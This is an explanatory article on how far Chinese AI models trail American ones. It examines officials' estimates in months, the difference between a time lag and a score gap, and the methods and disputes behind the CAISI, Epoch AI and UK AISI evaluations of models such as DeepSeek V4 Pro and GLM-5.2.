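# How far China trails the United States in frontier AI, and what would count as China moving ahead

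## What is meant by saying that China is months behind in AI?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and, increasingly, software agents that carry out long tasks unattended. The American models have so far been stronger, and people who follow the competition usually express the gap as a length of time. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said on a CNBC podcast in January 2026 that Chinese models had come closer than he would have expected a year or two earlier, and that "maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*).

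Hassabis made other claims that people often repeat along with the number, although they don't follow from it. He said that Chinese labs had shown they could get very close to the frontier, which is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. (People usually count only released models, since outsiders can't test the others.) But he said the labs had not shown they could invent something that goes beyond the frontier, "like a new transformer". The transformer is the neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and both ChatGPT and Google's own Gemini are built on it. Inventing something, he added, "is about 100 times harder than it is to copy it". He attributed the missing breakthroughs mostly to mindset, and described DeepMind as a "modern day Bell Labs" that does exploratory research as well as scaling up what is already known.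 He did not doubt Chinese talent, and said that China "definitely has" world-class engineering.

These four claims need different kinds of evidence. The lag can be checked against test results. The claim about innovation is that Hassabis hadn't "seen evidence of that yet", so one good counterexample would refute it. The factor of 100 could refer to money, years or failed attempts, and until someone specifies which, it is a figure of speech, though possibly for something real. Access to chips is an obvious alternative to the explanation based on research culture. Lin Junyang, technical lead of the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, told a conference in Beijing that same month that a Chinese firm had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American giants within three to five years. He blamed computing infrastructure, which he estimated was ten to a hundred times larger in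 the United States. Hassabis, who thinks exploratory research is the missing ingredient, describes the lab he runs as a place for that kind of research.

Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. A country could be two months behind without ever having invented anything in AI, or its products could be two years behind while its researchers publish an advance as important as the transformer.

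Two outlets misreported even the plain claim about months. Three days after the interview, TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that Hassabis had suggested the gap would close in a matter of months, and the summary above Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* said China could reach the frontier within a few months. Hassabis made no such forecast in the remarks that both were reporting, and a country that is six months behind can stay that far behind indefinitely.

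### The laboratories and their models

Five Chinese developers matter most for the comparison.

DeepSeek is a small laboratory whose R1 model shook stock markets in early 2025 because it performed well with less advanced chips and at a lower cost than its American counterparts. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, estimates that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees at the end of 2025 as Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Z.ai, which many reports still call Zhipu, makes GLM. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs its Doubao chatbot on its own models.

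*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs. In the sentence "China is months behind", then, "China" means whichever Chinese lab has the best model at the time.

Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, whereas most of the top American models are available only as a paid service. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a US House committee in April, said that Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama in popularity among open models. He also said that Chinese labs, especially startups, are short of compute (the computation, or the chips that supply it, used to train, test and run models). Two reasons are American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and scarcer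 capital.

The main releases since R1 run as follows ("by" marks a date at which a model was already out):

- January 2025: DeepSeek-R1.
- By April 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.
- By May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it the most capable Chinese model up to then, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.
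- June 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which in the judgment of Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* could match models like Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, that is, at acting on its own over many steps.
- July 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to take first place on the coding leaderboard of the ranking service Arena, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported.
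- By late November 2026: Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro was then the highest-placed Chinese model on the index that Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* consulted.

### What officials and commentators say

The figure that American politicians hear most often comes from David Sacks, a technology investor who served as the White House's "AI czar". In June 2025, he told an audience in Washington that "maybe they're 3-6 months" behind, according to *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025). TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, citing Reuters, reports that the White House then explained that he meant only models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. By June 2026, Sacks had left the post. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in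 an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

On both occasions he used the number to argue against heavy regulation. By his own account the American lead had grown by half or more, yet his policy conclusion stayed the same, which suggests that it didn't depend much on the number. He can reply that any lead shorter than a year is short enough to support his argument.

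Chan put the lag at "several months or more" in his testimony. Experts consulted in January 2026 for PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* also said months. Outside testers have measured similar lags. According to NDTV, the UK government's AI Security Institute looked at open-weight models and found a lag of four to seven months. The Decoder reports that CAISI found a lag of about eight months.

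Chan also thinks the question partly misses what China is trying to do. He argues that Chinese policymakers are competing in several areas at once, including cheap and efficient models, adoption, and putting AI into robots, cars and factories, and that artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) is not their main goal. If he's right, a lag in general capability shows where China stands in a race its government has not prioritized, though DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want to win it.

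Some people think the gap is mostly gone. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that the Chinese were "right there on AI models", though he has a stake in the answer because Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China. Axios read Stanford University's AI Index Report as suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

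Others expect the gap to widen. Richard Clode, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Janus Henderson, guessed in January 2026 that China was probably at its peak relative to the United States, because America's better infrastructure would give it an advantage over time. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware argued in November that the lag could reach nine months with tighter rules on renting chips abroad and with American labs better at stopping rivals from training on their models' outputs.

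Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they keep private. Testing released models cannot refute this. But American companies hold models back too, so each of these estimates of the lag could be too high or too low.

### A lag in time and a gap in score

The estimates above use two different measures. Sacks and Chan give a lag in months, which is the time from when an American model first reached some level of capability to when a Chinese model did. China Daily gives a score gap in percent, which is the difference between the best American and best Chinese scores on the same day, either on one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) or on an index that combines several benchmarks.

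If one runner passes every point on a course exactly six minutes after another, the lag is always six minutes, but the distance between them depends on how fast the leader has run during those six minutes. On flat ground, at 250 meters a minute, the leader is 1,500 meters ahead. The leader then slows to 100 meters a minute on a hill. Six minutes into the climb, when the second runner reaches the foot of the hill, the leader is only 600 meters ahead. The distance between them has shrunk by 60 percent, although the second runner is still six minutes behind. When the leader runs down the far side at 400 meters a minute, the distance grows to 2,400 meters, and the lag is still six minutes.

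For AI models the relation is the same:

$$\text{score gap} = \text{lag in months} \times \text{points per month that the leader gained over the lag}$$

Suppose the best American score on a test has been rising by 2 points a month. A Chinese model that is six months behind then trails by 12 points. If the best score rises by only half a point a month because the leading models are close to full marks, the same six-month lag is a gap of 3 points. A journalist could report this as near parity, even though the Chinese model would still be six months behind.

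This is why a shrinking percentage alone isn't enough to conclude that China is fewer months behind. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year. Strong releases such as GLM-5.2 make it plausible that Chinese labs did gain time that month, but to work out how much, one would also need to know how fast the best American score had been rising.

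Percentages from different sources can't be compared directly with each other either, because each depends on the test that produced it. Seven weeks after China Daily's figure of 3 percent, Tom's Hardware reported scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 65, a deficit of about 28 percent. The Chinese deficit is unlikely to have grown ninefold since early October. Tom's Hardware mentions a jump in capability among the American labs and a recent change in how Artificial Analysis computes its index.

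"Only months behind" and "far behind" can both be true, because if the leader speeds up, each month of lag means a larger gap in what the models can do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, claims that this is happening. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If so, a Chinese lab that stays the same number of months behind is falling further behind in capability.

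(The picture flatters the measurement in one respect. Runners follow a single course, while a model can be nearly level in mathematics and well behind in cybersecurity, which is roughly what CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A single lag is some sort of average over subjects.)

### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei's essay also made the number of months a political question in the autumn of 2026. He wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on safety can keep up. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries then agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments finally try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. China limits how far the second step can go. In the passage that Qian quotes, Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than the lead American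 companies hold, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

On this reasoning, the lag limits how much American labs can slow down without losing the lead. With Sacks's figure of six to nine months, a slowdown that sets them back four months leaves them two to five months ahead, and one that sets them back a year loses the lead. Amodei also writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than any of the leads quoted above. So, unless the lead grows, the United States cannot gain the time he hopes for by slowing down unilaterally and still stay ahead. It makes sense, then, that he also wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one).

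Subtracting the length of an American slowdown from the American lead assumes that Chinese labs keep the same pace whatever American labs do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this by comparing Chinese labs to a cyclist riding close behind another. The cyclist saves energy because there is less wind, and Chinese labs save effort by using what American labs have already shown to work. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would therefore slow down too, and the lead would shrink by less than the subtraction implies.

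Qian raises a different objection. On a trip to Washington, she heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, no one had a clear answer. She concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better", and Amodei's call for democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" likewise sets no stopping point. Her explanation is that people count China's other advantages as though they were AI capability, so they keep saying it is about to win even though evaluations have consistently shown its models months behind. One of her examples is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it lacks advanced chips, and extra power can't be turned into compute without them.

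Her objection seems right, though one could derive a threshold from Amodei's argument. The lead would have to cover the length of the planned slowdown, plus a margin for error in the estimate of the lead. Estimates range from three to nine months, so that margin would be a large part of the total. But someone would first have to say how long the slowdown should last, and then accept that a lead of that size is enough. Sacks's argument also doesn't specify how large a lead is enough. He told Fox Business that "every month counts", which implies that no lead is ever long enough to give any of it up.

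Others doubt that months are the right measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model is supposed to lead to military domination. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the real American advantage is compute, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. On that view, a slowdown looks acceptable even if it shortens the lead in months, as long as the United States keeps its advantage in chips.

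## How is a difference in capability converted into months?

To state a lag, an evaluator has to find out when American models were as good as a given Chinese model is now. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in four steps. It ran many models on many tasks. From the results it worked out one capability score for each model. It plotted the scores against release dates, which gives a rising line of record-setting American models and another of Chinese ones. Then it measured the horizontal distance between the two lines, which is the lag. (The vertical distance is the score gap.)

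### One score from many tests

Averaging each model's percentages would be a bad way to get the score. Evaluators rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, and a model that had taken only easy ones would come out ahead. Schools have this problem when students sit different exams, and psychometricians developed item response theory to deal with it. The theory estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together: a question that strong students miss is hard, and a student who answers hard questions is strong. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and assumes that

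$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$ solves task $j$, $\theta_i$ is the model's capability, $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $e$ is the constant 2.718... The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI can't observe $\theta$ or $\delta$ directly, so it estimates them by finding the values that best fit its table of results.

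The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds that model $i$ solves task $j$ are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{odds}_1}{\text{odds}_2} = e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2} = 10^{(s_1 - s_2)/400}$$

In the last expression, $s$ is capability on CAISI's published scale, which follows the convention of chess ratings. A model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving any given task, hard or easy. Psychometricians call this constant ratio specific objectivity, and it is one reason why *Models*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measurement, gives this formula (the Rasch model) a special status. It also means CAISI assumes that a model can't be far behind another at one kind of task and level with it at a different kind.

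### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

The research organization Epoch AI maintains the main alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has one more symbol:

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b])$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, which is its ECI score, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. Performance is the model's score on the whole benchmark, whereas CAISI's formula deals with single tasks. The slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength better, and the fit relies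 on it more in that range, whereas CAISI sets its benchmark weights by hand.

The ECI and CAISI also use different data. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, and Epoch relies on the other two sources to dilute the effect. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, the ECI uses the highest, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. CAISI instead gives every model the same budget and tools.

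The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, though the index belongs to Epoch alone. The paper says the method assumes a single number can capture a model's capabilities, "which is of course not the case". The researchers kept the assumption because it was simple, then tested how well it fit the data. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted numbers accounted for 71 percent of the variation on average. The errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's models tended to do the reverse. If American labs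 specialize like this, Chinese labs may too.

Using the theory for AI also raises a statistical worry. An exam board has thousands of students and perhaps fifty questions, while CAISI had 35 models and many hundreds of tasks. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations by Jiang and colleagues with few test-takers and many questions as a reason to check whether the fit recovers the true difficulties.

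### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek published V4 Pro's parameters, so CAISI could run the model on rented servers of its own. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, with the maximum amount of reasoning, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to make sure that nothing was misconfigured. It then tested the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks from five domains:

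| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% | 20% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% | 10% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting a tool in another programming language) | 44% | 60% | 78% | 10% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | 10% |
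| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | 10% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% | 20% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% | 6.7% |
| **Fitted score** | | **800** | **999** | **1260** | |

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, meaning their makers have not published the questions, so developers can't have trained models on them. The "semi-private" ARC-AGI-2 set is a slightly weaker case, because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. The last column comes from applying these two rules to the nine tests.

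On the tests in which a model works as an agent, CAISI also limited how much text the model could process. The limit was one million weighted tokens each for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. A token is a word or part of a word. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later evaluation with the same limits, defines the weighting. Tokens the model writes count in full, new tokens it reads count at 23 percent, and all tokens it reads, including repeats, count at an additional 2 percent.

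V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260, each with a 95 percent margin of plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has $10^{460/400} \approx 14$ times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1, GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1 and solves it about 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61 percent of the time.

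The percentages in the table show a smaller gap than that. On the hacking puzzles, 71 percent against 32 is only about five times the odds. But a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty, and the tasks that both models solve or both fail hide most of the difference. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, both models nearly always solve 25, neither can solve another 25, and V4 Pro solves half of the remaining 50, for a score of 50 percent. GPT-5.5, with fourteen times the odds on each task, solves about 47 of the remaining 50 and scores about 72 percent.

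To convert the difference in capability into months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro most resembled. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4 Pro. CAISI also reports that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

### The dispute over the eight months

CAISI made a second comparison using the results that DeepSeek had chosen to publish. On those, V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. V4 Pro's estimated lag is therefore two months if DeepSeek picks the tests and eight months if CAISI does.

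DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), suggests that the model trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", because on standard reasoning benchmarks it beats GPT-5.2 but falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, the model performed better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Opus 4.5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* interprets the report as an admission that V4 matches models about half a year old. The main disagreement is over whether the gap is three to six months or eight.

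The table shows where the difference in score comes from. In science and mathematics, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead. It falls well behind on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which together make up half of the total by the weights above. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open-weight models, object that these three tests explain the huge difference in score and that each has something odd about it. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and used the fitted model to extrapolate the rest. PortBench is private to CAISI, so nobody outside can check the result. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

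CAISI responds that it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. That rules out choosing tests after seeing where the Chinese model does badly, but a suite fixed in advance can still be lopsided, and outsiders can't check PortBench. PortBench has to be secret to work, though, and leaving it out doesn't change the overall result much. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, made ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public. V4 Pro is far behind GPT-5.5 on both, and clearly behind Opus 4.6, the model it supposedly equals.

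Scores on SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench don't show whether DeepSeek trained its model for the public tests. V4 Pro drops from 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, to 44 percent on PortBench. But OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini drops just as far, from 73 to 41 percent, and GPT-5.5 hardly drops at all. A simpler explanation for this pattern is that PortBench is harder and still separates strong models from middling ones, which SWE-Bench Verified no longer does.

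Brand and Lambert argue more broadly, about both CAISI's evaluation and the ECI, that evaluators should test each model with the software and prompts that suit it best. CAISI gave the models a plain setup, in which the model issues commands, reads the output and tries again until its budget runs out. Developers train their models to work inside richer software such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert argue that a plain setup can make models look unable to port applications to another language, even though the software tool Bun had by then been moved from Zig to Rust with a million lines of changes. Their proposal would presumably raise all the models' scores, and it isn't obvious that Chinese models would gain more. Brand, who wrote most of the passage, thinks the gap between open and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

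Prompts can affect benchmark scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer, it used a custom prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

### How the rules change the number of months

Suppose that everyone agreed on the scores. The lag would still depend on several choices.

The length of the gap depends partly on which date is used for the American model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a Chinese model that equals o3 is four months further behind if the count starts with the announcement. Release dates are fairer for comparing products, since Chinese labs also finish models before releasing them, but the announcement date better shows when the American lab had the capability.

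Less obviously, the lag also depends on whether it is counted from the first or the last day the American frontier was at the Chinese model's level. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and measures how long it has been since the leading American model was last "the same or worse", treating scores within one ECI point as the same. Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94, on April 7, 2026, exactly eight months after GPT-5 reached 150 on August 7, 2025. But the American frontier barely moved after GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153 on November 18. Counting from the last day before that jump, as Epoch's wording implies, GLM-5.1 was less than five months behind when it came out. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 counts from GPT-5's release. This difference in counting may explain some of the disagreement between published lags.

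But Epoch's rule also lengthens the average lag, because Epoch measures the lag every day, and it grows by a day each day between Chinese releases. If Chinese labs caught up to within six months once every four months, the lag would grow from six months to ten before each release and would average eight. Measuring only on release days would give six.

CAISI smooths out these jumps by fitting a straight line to each country's record-setters, the models that beat all earlier models from the same country. One lucky release then affects the result less. The lines in its GLM-5.2 assessment start with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. Unless the two lines are parallel, any single figure for the lag holds only at the score where it was measured. Suppose the American line climbs 40 points a month, the Chinese line climbs 30, and the lag at a score of 600 is six months.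 American models need 15 months to gain the next 600 points and Chinese models need 20, so the lag at 1200 is eleven months.

The weighting of domains matters at least as much. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but that in cyber it matched Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older. V4 Pro had shown the reverse pattern, with cyber results that lowered its overall standing. CAISI had also changed the suite. It had dropped ARC-AGI-2, which had carried a fifth of the weight, and the cyber domain had a new test. On all seven of the software, science and mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of V4 Pro. The apparent improvement from eight months to six may therefore partly reflect the new suite as well as better hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* handles the same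 problem more transparently, at least for readers who care about one subject. It keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index and recomputes the models' scores using only the tests in one subject, such as mathematics.

Refitting an index can change the measured lag even when the models stay the same. In an early version of Epoch AI's scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.60 and o3 had 146.76, a gap of more than two points. In Epoch AI's data from 2026, they have 146.46 and 147.27, a gap of less than one point, so under the one-point rule DeepSeek-V3.2 now equals o3 instead of trailing it.

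All these problems get worse when the frontier moves slowly, because the same error in the score then corresponds to more time. If GPT-5 is near 800 on CAISI's scale, as its similarity to V4 Pro suggests, the frontier rose about 33 points a month over the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score equals nearly a month either way. From Opus 4.6 in February to GPT-5.5 in late April, the frontier rose about 100 points a month, so the same margin would equal little more than a week.

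The ECI has a bigger problem of this kind. The rate of progress Ho and colleagues found amounts to about 13 ECI points a year. Epoch's published interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.55 to 157.07, nearly nine months of progress at that rate. Much of this uncertainty is shared by all recent models, whose intervals extend upward by similar amounts, so it largely cancels in a comparison between two of them. But a two-point error in the difference between their scores would still change the estimated gap by about two months.

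The pace also affects any lag calculated by dividing a score gap by the points gained per month. At 33 points a month, the 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 would be a lag of 14 months. At 100 points a month, it would be less than five months. CAISI's figure of eight months lies between the two because the American frontier climbed slowly for most of that time and then very fast.

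## How many months do the independent measurements find?

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, whose comparison runs from 2023 to December 2025. On its index, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, by four at the least and 14 at the most. Every model that held the top score in those years was American. (Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind, Hassabis's own lab, as both American and British.)

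The 14-month lag presumably comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year, more than three times as long as any model since. The lag grew by a month every month until a Chinese lab matched GPT-4.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2025. In July, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3 on the index. Moonshot and DeepSeek released new flagship models before the end of the year, but no Chinese model beat that score by more than a few hundredths of a point. Over the same months, the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. So the lag grew by about five months between late July and the end of December, then shrank when stronger Chinese models arrived in early 2026. Anyone who measured only in July and December would have concluded that China was falling behind fast, and would have missed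 how quickly the lag narrowed by April.

### Open models against closed ones

Epoch's lowest figures come from a different comparison, between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

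Four months is surprisingly short for an 8-point gap. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take between six and seven months.

This is partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6 in the table that Epoch AI published with the May result. The closed frontier had stood at about 150 until November 18, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. It trailed the best closed model at the time by 6.1 points. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the deficit rose to 7.8 points, but the lag was still five months. Dividing 7.8 points by the usual pace gives more than six months, because the closed labs had gained their latest points faster than usual.

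Even so, four months looks low as an average. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released on January 27, scored 148.2, and GPT-5 had scored higher nearly six months earlier. Perhaps Epoch was more lenient here about which scores count as equal.

The increase from three months to four doesn't show much of a trend either. In October 2025, Epoch compared its 7-point gap to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 scores, those two models are less than 3 points apart because Epoch refitted the index in between.

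The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is not the same as China's lag behind the United States. Alibaba sells access to its Qwen Max models without publishing their parameters, so a strong Qwen Max would shorten the Chinese lag but not the open-weight lag. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, and a very good one would shorten the open-weight lag without changing China's. The difference could matter a lot in another year, but it hardly mattered in the first half of 2026, because the best open-weight models were Chinese and about as good as the best closed Chinese ones. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out with 151.6 points, Alibaba previewed the closed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2.

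### CAISI's tests

CAISI did not estimate a lag in months in its first comparison. In September 2025 it ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. The announcement quotes Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI is part of his department, which is a reason to check the scores as well as the summary.

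The scores do show a large difference, though only in some subjects. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it published the results next to those of the earlier models. These are five of the eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
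| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI didn't state a lag in months. Moonshot released the model five and a half months after Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22, and it still trailed Opus 4 on all three agentic benchmarks, so its lag on those was more than five and a half months. It was well ahead of Opus 4 in science and mathematics, and on the Stanford mathematics problems it beat GPT-5, which was then three months old.

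By July 2026, CAISI was measuring the lag by comparing the release dates of Chinese and American models with similar capabilities. It found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, and level with Opus 4.6 in cyber, a lag of about four. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5.

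### Tests of hacking ability

Government testers have tested cyber skills most closely because these are what worry them when a lab publishes a model's parameters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the July 2026 findings of AISI, the UK institute. AISI's two kinds of test gave different lags.

One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, in four grades of difficulty from novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. In all four grades, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

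The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into step by step. The one AISI describes in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and a model that stalls may lack either the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

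AISI's headline figure of four to seven months covers both models, but it understates V4 Pro's lag on the cyber range, which was more than seven months. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months before V4 Pro and which wasn't at the cyber frontier even then.

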